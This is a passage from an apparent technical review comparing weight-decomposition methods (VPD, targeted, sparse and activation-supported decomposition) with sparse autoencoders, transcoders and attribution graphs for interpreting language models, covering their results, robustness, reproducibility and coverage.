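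$$\text{score}(t,s)=\sum_{c,c'}(v_c\cdot x_t)\,(u_c\cdot u'_{c'})\,(v'_{c'}\cdot x_s).$$

Here $v_c$ and $u_c$ are the row and column of a query subcomponent, and $v'_{c'}$ and $u'_{c'}$ are those of a key subcomponent. The first and last factors measure how strongly the two positions activate the pair. The middle factor comes from the weights alone and differs between heads. (The formula leaves out a rotation that makes this factor depend on the distance between the positions.) The second layer has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, so each head has only 720 pairs to consider.

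One pair of subcomponents accounts for much of the layer's attention to recent tokens. Both are active at nearly every token, and they interact most strongly at short distances. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect on this pattern. One head attends to recent tokens more than the rest, so a researcher looking for a single "previous-token head" would have found it but missed the contribution of the others.

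The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to the boundaries between phrases, at short distances in some heads and longer ones in others. Another pair connects verbs like "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it", mostly in one head and less in a second. It is a crude detector that sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

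These results give a fuller account of where attention goes than of what it does. The team listed the value subcomponents that tend to be active with each pair, but did not trace how later layers use the information. They suspect that attention to phrase boundaries helps the model close brackets and quotations.

### Six parts or 150

A single prediction still involves hundreds of subcomponents across the preceding text. To study one, the team searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that could produce it. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. The search found six subcomponents that give "her" a probability of 0.895 when all the others are removed.

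Four of the six subcomponents carry the information that a princess is female to the next position through attention in the last layer. The other two detect the verb "lost" and raise the probability of a pronoun. But when an adversary could choose the strengths of the subcomponents outside these six, four optimization steps reduced the probability of "her" to below 0.0005.

When the team required the selected subcomponents to withstand an adversary, the search kept 150. Most of the six remained and were among the most influential. The rest presumably matter too, for instance by suppressing other continuations. Even this larger set isn't fully robust, since an adversary lowers the probability of "her" to 0.443. The team did not try to explain all 150.

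Comparing the two sets shows that the usual ablation tests can mislead. The six-part circuit is short and plausible, and it works on a similar sentence about a lady. It also does better than the full model, which was a warning sign in earlier circuit studies too. In another example, the model has to close an angle bracket after "< u , v". Removing the relevant attention outputs in the second layer of the full model reduces the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. If all the supposedly unimportant parts have already been removed, removing those outputs leaves the probability at about 1. An experimenter using only the reduced model would conclude that this layer's attention was irrelevant.

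The larger sets may make short explanations less likely, but they overlap. For "The prince lost", the search kept 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the princess set. Work on one prompt can therefore reduce the work needed on the next.

### Rewriting one part by hand

If a subcomponent has one job, changing it should change one behavior. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons such as ":)" and ";(". They found several subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that respond to the eyes of an emoticon but seldom to the same punctuation elsewhere. They kept one subcomponent's row, so that it would still respond in the same places, and replaced its column with one that strongly raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

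The manual edit required no training, and the researchers could predict its effect. They also fine-tuned small adapters on the same matrix to make the same change while disturbing other predictions as little as possible. At the same success rate, an adapter trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit, both near emoticons and in general text. One trained on only 10 examples did better near emoticons but worse elsewhere.

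The comparison favors fine-tuning slightly more than it appears to, because the team used the subcomponent to find the adapters' training examples, which someone without a decomposition would have had to collect another way. But the team acknowledges that it cherry-picked the task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted almost entirely to emoticons. One successful edit is therefore little evidence of how many other behaviors are as easy to isolate.

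### How much of the model the needed parts recover

An explanation that names 205 subcomponents per token is useful only if those subcomponents account for most of the model's performance. One test is to remove everything else and measure the cross-entropy loss. The loss rises from 2.71 for the original model to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on how important a subcomponent must be to be kept.

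Late in training, a model needs a great deal of computation to lower its loss slightly, so this increase is more significant than it looks. *Pretraining compute recovered* takes this into account. It is the percentage of the original model's training computation that had been used by the time its loss fell to the reduced model's level.

| Version of the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
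|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded subcomponents at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With only the needed parts, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8–12% of its training. Most of what the original learned after that point, at least as measured by this loss, depends on parts that the method labels unneeded. The third row also supports this, since leaving those parts in at random strengths gives better predictions than removing them.

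The first 12% of training accounts for most of the total fall in loss, so the explanation is better than the percentage might suggest. The reduced model typically gives the correct token about 20–27% less probability than the original. But the missing part probably includes much of the rarer and subtler behavior that an inspector would want to find. There are few results to compare the 12% figure with. Bushnaq and colleagues cite 10% for GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder replacing the activations at a single layer, though percentages from models with different training aren't strictly comparable.

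### How well the parts withstand an adversary

The requirement that distinguishes VPD from earlier methods is also the one it meets least well. The team measured how far an adversary could move the model's predictions by changing only the strengths of unneeded parts. The damage depends on how many optimization steps the adversary takes:

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
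| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. The predictions at 160 steps are therefore far worse than uniform guessing, even though every part the method classifies as important is still at full strength.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue against aiming for complete robustness, and suggest testing whether a decomposition withstands the removals that people would plausibly make, such as deleting everything specific to biology. In theory, a network in superposition can contain many inactive circuits that each add a little noise, which normally cancels out. An adversary can remove just the circuits whose noise pushes one way, as in the earlier example with 100 parts, and so change the output even though the decomposition is sensible. To achieve complete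 robustness, researchers would then have to call nearly everything important, and they would lose the short explanation.

This is a reasonable argument against expecting a divergence of zero, but it doesn't explain a divergence of 25. The test makes the adversary use the same strengths for all 128 texts in a batch, to keep it from exploiting noise in a single text. A combination that ruins predictions across the whole batch is therefore more likely to reflect a systematic flaw. The team seems to agree, since it lists the lack of robustness as a limitation and expects that better methods could make the results substantially more robust. Nobody yet knows how much robustness is needed for explanations of single predictions to combine into an explanation of the model.

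### Fewer units, but not clearly fewer numbers

The count of 9,972 live subcomponents makes the model sound much smaller than it is. A subcomponent of an attention matrix has a row and a column of 768 numbers each, or 1,536 in total. For an MLP matrix, the two lengths are 768 and 3,072, or 3,840 numbers in total. The live subcomponents therefore hold between 15 million numbers, if all were from attention matrices, and 38 million, if all were from MLP matrices, compared with 28 million in the original matrices.

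Whether the subcomponents hold fewer numbers than the original weights depends on the layer. In the second layer, 386 of the 848 live subcomponents are in attention, so together the 848 hold about 2.4 million numbers, a third of the original 7.1 million. In the first layer, at most 3,072 of the 3,709 can be in attention, so the 3,709 hold at least 7.2 million. These totals leave out the remainder that makes the subcomponents sum exactly to the original weights. The remainder is small in value, but it is a matrix of the original size.

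Splitting the weights gives a reader subcomponents that can be labelled. At an hour each, one researcher could examine all 9,972 in about five years of full-time work. At Gao and colleagues' pace of nine weights a day, the original 28 million weights would take more than 12,000 years. The 205 subcomponents in use at one token hold fewer than 800,000 numbers, less than 3% of the original. But spending an hour on examples of where a subcomponent is active doesn't check each of its weights or show how it combines with others.

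### What remains unread

The decomposition omits the embedding matrix, which gives each token its starting vector and, in this model, also turns the final vector into a score for each token. This matrix has about 39 million parameters, more than half the model's total. It may be easier to interpret than the other matrices because each row belongs to a known token, but an account of the whole model would have to include it.

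The network that assigns importance is even larger. Its dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, about 19 times as many as the matrices it helps to explain. Researchers can check its results by ablation without reading its parameters, but they rely on it to identify which 205 parts matter at a given token, and nobody has explained how it does this.

Interactions between the parts are also poorly understood. Bushnaq and colleagues draw graphs whose arrows represent one subcomponent's influence on another, estimated from gradients. Such a graph shows which subcomponents affected a prediction, but it doesn't contain enough information to compute the prediction. In the MLPs, the output of one set of subcomponents passes through 3,072 nonlinear neurons before it reaches the next set, and several subcomponents can affect the same neuron. An early analysis suggests that strong interactions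 mostly occur within groups of related subcomponents or involve a few subcomponents that interact with almost all the others. However, the analysis uses a crude measure of interaction that doesn't capture how much the interactions affect the output.

These may also not be the only parts the method could have found. The team repeated the decomposition with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical matrices and near 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.28. Before training it was 0.01, so the runs find something in common, but much of the detail differs. The method may not have converged on the right parts, or the network may have many equally good decompositions, a possibility the team takes seriously. In the second case, a label like "responds to opening brackets" could accurately describe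 a part of one decomposition that has no exact counterpart in another.

Using VPD on another model usually requires changing six settings, three of which need extensive tuning, according to the team's guide. If the penalty on importance is too high, the parts no longer reproduce the model, and if it is too low, too many parts are active at once. Larger models will probably also need a larger importance network and an adversary that takes more steps.

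## Attempts to read the weights of larger models

VPD's developers have used it, an adversarial method for splitting weights into simple parts, to decompose one language model with 67 million parameters. Three other methods from 2026 work on larger models, each by dropping something that VPD requires. Targeted decomposition explains a model only on inputs that the researcher chooses. Sparse Weight Decomposition approximates each matrix and doesn't look for parts that are needed on some inputs but not others. Activation-supported decomposition doesn't require that its parts add up to the original weights, or that the unneeded parts be removable in any combination.

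### Explaining only chosen inputs

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, extract only the parts of the weights that a model uses on chosen text, which can be two prompts or a whole programming language. Everything else in a matrix $W$ stays in one large catch-all part, $\Delta$:

$$W=\sum_c U_cV_c^{\top}+\Delta.$$

Training uses both the chosen text and general text. On the chosen text, an adversary can remove any share of $\Delta$, so the small parts have to produce the right output by themselves. On general text, $\Delta$ stays at full strength. The penalty for using many parts applies to both kinds of text but doesn't count $\Delta$, so whatever the model uses only on general text ends up in $\Delta$.

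Their broadest test used CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, as the chosen text for the four-layer model that Bushnaq's team had decomposed. It took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and found 1,638 subcomponents. A model built from these subcomponents alone has a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and 2 or more on every other language tested. On English, it tends to repeat "the". Even 0.6 is not small, since it means the reduced model typically assigns 45% less probability than the original does to the tokens the original would choose.

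Some of the parts are very specific. One matters for indentation in CSS but not in Python, and another helps predict a unit such as "px" after a number. Removing such a part made predictions worse on CSS but didn't change them on other languages.

The most convincing test used a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. Python programmers nearly always write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". With only "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" as the chosen text, the method found 248 subcomponents. Vigouroux and Sharkey picked two pairs, each with one subcomponent specific to numpy and one specific to pandas. Within each pair, they swapped the columns, which determine what each subcomponent adds to the output, and kept the rows, so each subcomponent still responded to the same prompt. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas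 as" with "np", including in ordinary code. Its predictions on most other text hardly changed, even where the original predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons.

The swap is better evidence than an ablation, because training rewards parts for being safe to remove but never for having exchangeable outputs. The researchers also tried it only on these two pairs, so they didn't select them from many attempts. But they acknowledge that a short memorized phrase is an easy target. The general text was also essential. When they trained on the two prompts alone, the parts reproduced both completions, but removing those parts disrupted unrelated text.

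The number of subcomponents the targeted method finds depends heavily on the chosen text. In the four-layer model, it found 77 for the same two prompts, although 1,708 subcomponents of the full decomposition are active on them. With so little text, mechanisms that always act together can merge into one subcomponent. The method also found fewer than 1,708 subcomponents for all of CSS, so its low counts don't mean that the model's computation is simple.

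A targeted decomposition can also miss backup mechanisms. If either of two mechanisms can produce the right output alone, the penalty favors keeping one and leaving the other in $\Delta$. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy model with two interchangeable copying mechanisms, and their method missed many of the parts involved. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS results. Deleting every known part of a behavior may therefore leave a working backup in the model.

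The reduction in work applies to one topic at a time. At 7% each, decomposing about 14 topics as broad as CSS would take as much work as decomposing the whole model. An inspector also has to know which inputs to choose, and a behavior nobody suspects would stay in the catch-all part.

### Making the connections sparse

Each subcomponent in VPD reads from every input channel and writes to every output channel, which takes 3,840 numbers for an MLP output matrix in GPT-2 Small. Yan and colleagues make each part sparse by approximating a matrix as $W \approx AB$, where both factors are mostly zeros. Each unit between the two factors computes one number from a limited set of input channels and passes it to a limited set of output channels. In their sparser setting, a unit in the same GPT-2 Small matrix has 768 connections on average.

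The zeros make it impossible to copy $W$ perfectly. The method runs a small sample of text through the model and minimizes the error in the copy's outputs on that text. This makes the copy most accurate for the inputs the matrix usually receives.

One test was to find the units that help GPT-2 Small complete a range of years with a later year. Keeping the model's full margin on this task took 12,303 connections in the sparse version of one MLP matrix and 184,320 in a transcoder, an added network that imitates the same computation with sparsely active features. Exact factorizations with few zeros also needed more connections than the sparse version, so the reduction comes from sparsity and not just from factorizing the matrix. But at Gao and colleagues' pace of nine weights per researcher-day, one person would still need more than five years to read the smaller circuit, which covers only one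 matrix's contribution to one task.

Yan's team also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small at once, using 26.8 million nonzero numbers in place of 85 million. The loss was 3.90, and fine-tuning the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44. A sparse model that they trained from scratch, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45 but needed more than a hundred times as much text. However, that model was a weak baseline, because only 68% of its weights were zero, compared with 99.9% in Gao's sparsest models, and it had completed less than three-fifths of its planned training. Compressing GPT-2 directly avoids the bridges that Gao's team used to relate a sparse model to a dense one, but the fine-tuned copy is no longer quite GPT-2, so an explanation of it may not hold for the original.

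In larger models, the team replaced only one matrix at a time. They tested three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and Qwen3.5-27B. Replacing the matrix in Qwen3.5-27B with factors that had a quarter as many nonzero entries lowered the loss by only 0.0004. This is a weak test of how well the factors copy the matrix, because the matrix holds about 0.3% of the model's weights and ordinary text may hardly depend on it. Small errors also accumulate. In GPT-2 Small, replacing one matrix at a similar sparsity raised the loss by 0.008, but after the team replaced all 48, fine-tuning lowered the loss by 0.46.

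### Tying each part to a feature

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that the weights alone allow too many decompositions, and use the activations to narrow the choice. Their method trains a sparse autoencoder and a set of weight parts together. Each feature has one weight part, which is on only when the feature is active. The method approximates the matrix's output on an input $x$ by

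$$\hat y=\sum_c g_c\,(v_c\cdot x)\,u_c,$$

where $g_c$ is 1 if feature $c$ is active and 0 otherwise. About 32 features are active at a typical token. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of both the residual stream and the matrix's own output. VPD compares the model's final predictions instead, and in a deep model these reveal little about what a single matrix should do.

Cao and colleagues tested one matrix in each of three models, GPT-2 Small, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B. In their intruder test, a language model gets four passages that activate one part and a fifth that activates a different part, and has to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20.

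| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-supported | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

VPD scored no better than guessing on Gemma. Some of the gap comes from counting a VPD part as on even when its importance was tiny. With a cutoff of 0.1, its score on GPT-2 Small rose to 0.53, but it reached only 0.22 on Gemma and 0.26 on Qwen. Yan and colleagues also had trouble with VPD, which was still less accurate than the other methods on a single GPT-2 matrix after 1.6 billion tokens of training. Both teams used VPD as a baseline for their own methods, and it is hard to tune, so a specialist might have done better. Still, two independent failures are a reason to doubt that VPD will work on larger models without changes.

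The intruder test measures whether people can recognize when a part is on, but not what the part's weights do. To test the weights' effects, Cao and colleagues removed the parts with the strongest estimated effect on a chosen feature and measured which features changed. In Qwen-3-8B, the change was 6.7 times more concentrated on the chosen feature than when they removed random parts. But the chosen feature still accounted for only about 5% of the total change, and the rest was in features they hadn't meant to affect.

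The parts don't have to add up to the original weights, so they could give similar outputs by a different computation. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their formula, which makes the distinction between reading weights and reading features less clear. When they added VPD's requirements to the transcoder, most of its scores got worse.

Their most ambitious experiment decomposed all of GPT-2 Small's attention and MLP matrices together and looked for the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found for completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The experiment identified one part that signals a repeated name and another that signals a repeated sequence, both of which feed the head that steers attention away from "John". Removing one query part and one key part from that head's weights substantially reduced its attention to the repeated name. These results add detail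 inside heads that the earlier study had treated as single units. But the researchers used the earlier circuit to decide where to look, and they traced it on only one prompt. They found no part specific to "Mary", and many parts seemed to have the same meaning for no known reason.

The decomposition has 442,368 parts, which contain about a billion numbers, 12 times as many as the matrices they describe contain. At an hour per part, one researcher would need more than 200 years to examine them.

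### How much of each model anyone has read

The table compares how much of each model the methods covered with how much anyone then examined. Percentages are of all the model's parameters unless stated otherwise.

| Method | Model | Weights covered | What was examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | Four layers, 67 million parameters | All 24 attention and MLP matrices (42%) | Automated labels for 10,000 parts; a few attention patterns and predictions in detail |
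| Targeted | The same model | Parts used on CSS | A shortlist of CSS-specific parts |
| Targeted | 12 layers, 85 million parameters outside embeddings | Parts used on two prompts (about 1% of the 85 million at most) | The effect of removing each part; swaps of two pairs |
| Sparse Weight Decomposition | GPT-2 Small | All 48 matrices (68%) | Automated labels for a handful of units |
| Sparse Weight Decomposition | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 3 billion | One MLP matrix per model | Circuit sizes |
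| Sparse Weight Decomposition | Qwen3.5-27B | One MLP matrix (0.3%) | Circuit sizes |
| Activation-supported | GPT-2 Small | All 72 matrices (68%) | One known circuit on one prompt; a few MLP examples |
| Activation-supported | Gemma-2-2B | One MLP matrix (0.8%) | Automated scores for samples of parts |
| Activation-supported | Qwen-3-8B | One attention matrix (0.2%) | Automated scores for samples of parts |

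The counts of 48 and 72 matrices for GPT-2 Small cover the same weights. The count is 48 when each layer's query, key and value matrices are counted as one, which is how the model's file stores them, and 72 when they are counted separately.

A method can work on a model with 27 billion parameters by processing just one of its matrices, but to read the model, researchers would have to decompose hundreds of matrices without letting the errors build up, then explain the parts and how they interact. GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, appears to be the largest language model with a published decomposition of all its attention and MLP matrices. Qwen3.5-27B is more than 200 times larger. Even in GPT-2 Small, researchers have examined only a tiny fraction of the parts. Yan and colleagues warn against treating their method as proof that a model is understood or safe.

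### Would another run find the same parts?

If a decomposition reveals what is in the weights, two runs on the same model should find the same parts. VPD's subcomponents had an average similarity of only 0.28 between runs. This figure overstates the disagreement because it compares whole rank-one matrices, whose similarity is the similarity of their rows multiplied by that of their columns. Bushnaq and colleagues also measured the two separately and found an average of 0.52 for the rows and 0.48 for the columns, compared with 0.13 before training.

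Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's own output reached 0.81, but those trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, reached only 0.44. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the training objective, because many sets of parts can produce the same final output. The more consistent parts aren't necessarily more accurate, though, because training on each layer's output also rewards reproducing noise in the activations that doesn't affect the model's predictions.

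Two runs can also differ without either being wrong. Suppose a mechanism copies two numbers unchanged. Its matrix has many exact splits, including

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

One run might find the first split and another run the second. Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that only the sum of the parts is then meaningful. Query and key matrices have a similar freedom, since both can change together and still match each other. When the two researchers decomposed the four-layer model twice for the numpy and pandas prompts, the rows agreed closely, but the columns in the query and key matrices agreed less well. They also decomposed the model for each prompt separately, and 69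 of the 77 parts from the joint run had a strong match. These results are encouraging, but two short prompts leave much less room for disagreement than a whole language does.

If interchangeable splits were the main cause, groups of parts should agree better than single parts. Sparse autoencoders show this pattern. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared 96 random seeds and found that individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but the subspaces they spanned did reappear. For VPD, grouping barely helped. When Bushnaq's team clustered subcomponents into larger components, the average similarity was 0.32, although a better clustering method might raise it.

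Finer decompositions may be less reproducible. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 92% of the features in a 512-feature autoencoder had a match when the autoencoder was trained with another seed, but only 55% did in one with 32,768 features. Activation-supported decomposition uses autoencoder features to choose among possible splits of the weights, so if the features change between runs, the weight parts probably do too. Yan and colleagues describe their circuits as "local and non-unique", because the units can depend on the sample text, the starting point and the number of zeros.

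If many decompositions are equally faithful, as Bushnaq and colleagues think possible, an inspector could use any of them to predict and test behavior. The numpy swap changes the model in the same way whether or not another run would find the same parts. But finding no part with a worrying role in one decomposition is much weaker evidence than finding one, because another run might find one.

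## Feature-level methods on large models, and how they compare

Researchers who study activations have worked on far larger models than GPT-2 Small, including commercial ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their methods scale better partly because they only have to describe what a layer computes, not explain how its weights compute it.

### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It contains a dictionary of directions $d_i$, one for each feature, and usually has many more features than the activation vector $x$ has numbers. An encoder computes how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder adds the features back together:

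$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b),\qquad \hat x=\sum_i f_i\,d_i.$$

Training minimizes

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction, the second penalizes heavy use of features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by making every $f_i$ tiny and every $d_i$ long.

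Suppose a model stores three features in two neurons, along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). If only the second feature is present, at strength 2, the neurons' activations are −1 and 1.73. The first neuron would also be at −1 if only the third feature were present at the same strength, so its value alone doesn't identify the feature. An encoder that takes the dot product of the activations with each direction gets −1, 2 and −1. ReLU turns the negative numbers into zero, which leaves the second feature at strength 2, and the decoder rebuilds the activations exactly.

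The same encoder does worse when the first two features are both present at strength 2. The activations are then 1 and 1.73, and the encoder computes 1, 1 and −2. It identifies the right features but at half their true strength, so the reconstruction is half the size it should be, and the missing half is reconstruction error.

A larger dictionary could remove this error by adding a fourth feature, along (0.5, 0.866), for cases where the first two occur together. One feature at strength 2 then reconstructs the activations perfectly, with a penalty of $2\lambda$. The correct description, with two features at strength 2, has a penalty of $4\lambda$. If the combination is common, training therefore favors a feature that the model doesn't have.

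Barez and colleagues recount that by mid-2024, sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of parameters. Anthropic trained one with about 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on a layer of GPT-4. Each autoencoder's features describe the activations at a single point in the network, not the computation between layers.

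### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes an MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output. Each feature reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to another, much like a neuron in a far wider MLP where few neurons are active at once. Researchers can run the model with the transcoder in place of the MLP.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

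$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,f^{\ell'}.$$

A single cross-layer feature can replace separate copies of the same feature in several consecutive layers, which makes the resulting circuits shorter. The training objective is again a reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty levels off for strongly active features, so it approximates a count of the active features.

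The team trained dictionaries of up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Each feature in the 18-layer model has about ten vectors: one for reading and an average of nine for writing to different layers. The largest dictionary for that model therefore has about 100 million vectors. Even if the residual stream were only 768 numbers wide, as in GPT-2 Small, those vectors would contain about 77 billion numbers.

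### How an attribution graph explains one prediction

An attribution graph shows which features led to a prediction on a particular prompt. To make one, Ameisen and colleagues first run the model, record its attention patterns and normalization scaling factors, and hold both fixed. They then replace the MLPs with transcoder features and add an error node at each layer and position to supply whatever the features failed to reconstruct, so the output matches the original model's exactly.

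With attention and normalization fixed, the only nonlinearity left is the threshold at which each feature turns on. The direct influence of a source feature $s$ on a target $t$ is then a simple product,

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the direct paths between the two. The target's input is the sum of these influences. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, it contributes 2. If another feature contributes −0.5 and an error node contributes 1, the total is 2.5, and 40% of it has no explanation.

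About a hundred features are active at each token, and the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. An algorithm therefore prunes the graph, typically removing nine-tenths of the nodes while reducing the share of the behavior explained by only 20%. The pruned graph still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group similar features by hand and draw a much simpler diagram.

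*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph for this prompt contained a path from Dallas to Texas, another from Texas and "capital" to Austin, and a shortcut that skipped Texas. Suppressing the Dallas features in the actual model weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland made the model answer "Sacramento".

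The researchers also found evidence of planning. When the model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written the second line. Suppressing these features changed how the second line ended. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

Such experiments need careful reading because the method holds activations at chosen values up to some layer, which guarantees that any direct effects before that layer match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's answer the most important evidence, which is why the switch from Austin to Sacramento is convincing.

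The researchers roughly estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though "satisfying" has no exact definition. They add that even in the successful cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Other researchers can now make such graphs for popular open models with software described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

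### What the features fail to reconstruct

The corrected model's match with the original is little evidence of the features' quality. Error nodes supply whatever the features miss, so the outputs would match even if every feature were useless. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, and the graph has no arrows leading into them, so an explanation that reaches one can't be traced back any further.

A better measure is how well the model works with features alone. With the largest dictionary, the features-only version of the 18-layer model made the same top prediction as the original on 50% of the test prompts. Errors accumulate from layer to layer in this version. Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the match would presumably be closer on easier text.

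The earlier GPT-4 result, in which 10% of pretraining compute was recovered, is more discouraging because the 16-million-feature autoencoder replaced the activations at only one layer. According to Braun and colleagues, a transcoder with any finite number of features will always leave some error.

The features an autoencoder misses may matter more to an inspector than the ones it finds. An autoencoder reduces its loss most by representing common patterns with large activations. A pattern that appears once in a billion tokens contributes almost nothing to the loss, even if it triggers the behavior the inspector most wants to find.

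### Why the model looked there

An attribution graph takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why the model attended to the first word. Ameisen and colleagues asked the 18-layer model to complete the acronym for a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" after the N. The graph traced D, A and G back to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", and showed hardly any influence from "National". The team suspects that "National" mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph leaves out.

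This is a serious omission, because attention often selects which earlier tokens the model uses. In the circuit that closes quotations in Gao's sparse model, the important step is finding the opening quote, and a graph with fixed attention wouldn't explain that step. Kamath and colleagues later extended attribution graphs to attention. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, that extension, unlike their VPD method, doesn't split attention layers into functional parts that can span several heads.

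### Connections that hold for every prompt

Attribution graphs explain one prompt at a time. To explain the model more generally, researchers would like to read the connections between features directly, without any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call these connections global weights. They found that interference often makes global weights harder to interpret than attribution graphs, but they used them successfully to study how the model adds small numbers.

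Interference arises because millions of directions can't all be at right angles in a space with only thousands of dimensions. In a stream 1,000 numbers wide, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.03, where 1 means they are identical. If one feature receives input from 10 million others, nearly 8,000 of them will overlap with it by more than 0.1 by chance alone. A real connection with an overlap of 0.1 couldn't be picked out from these chance overlaps.

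Most accidental connections do no harm while the model runs, because the two features they link are almost never active together. An attribution graph avoids these connections by including only features active on the prompt. But it loses the main advantage of reading weights, which apply to every input, including those nobody has tried.

### Feature splitting

Enlarging a dictionary often splits a broad feature into several narrow ones. A feature for punctuation might become separate features for commas in lists, in dates and in code. In the extreme case, the dictionary becomes a lookup table with one feature for every training example.

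A related problem is absorption. If a dictionary has features for both "city" and "Dallas", the "city" feature may stay off whenever the text mentions Dallas, because using both would increase the penalty. Someone relying on the "city" label would then miss those cases for no visible reason. Barez and colleagues also list duplicate features, features that never activate, and features that change with the random seed.

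Bushnaq and colleagues measured splitting in the four-layer model they had decomposed. They compared a transcoder with about 4,000 features per layer to one with about 32,000, and counted two features as a match if their output directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In the smaller transcoder, 57.0% of features had more than one match in the larger one. They also compared a VPD run at half the usual capacity to one at four times the usual capacity, and only 2.7% of the parts from the smaller run had more than one match in the larger one.

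The contrast is less impressive than it looks because many of the VPD parts may have had no match, which would also keep the number of multiple matches low. Between VPD runs that differed only in their random seed, the average similarity of the closest output directions was 0.48, just under the cutoff.

The number of live parts is better evidence. As the team raised VPD's capacity from half to four times the usual amount, the number of live parts stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and neither accuracy nor sparsity changed much, while the number of features the transcoders used grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. VPD's count here is below the 9,972 live parts in the main decomposition, probably because the comparison covers only MLP matrices.

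VPD resists splitting because the output must stay right with any combination of unneeded parts removed, including none. Suppose a mechanism copies two numbers unchanged, and a method splits it into four parts that copy along directions 45 degrees apart. For an input along one of these directions, the matching part alone gives the right output, but all four together give twice that. VPD's training penalizes this error, whereas a transcoder turns the other three features off and still gives the right output.

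### Circuits of ordinary neurons

All of these problems come from the added dictionary, so a method without one would avoid them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of a model's own neurons are sometimes small enough to read. Most researchers had assumed they would be too large.

They studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They used four sentence patterns, including harder ones such as "The secretaries near the cars have". To score a circuit $C$, they applied mean ablation to every other node and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right verb form:

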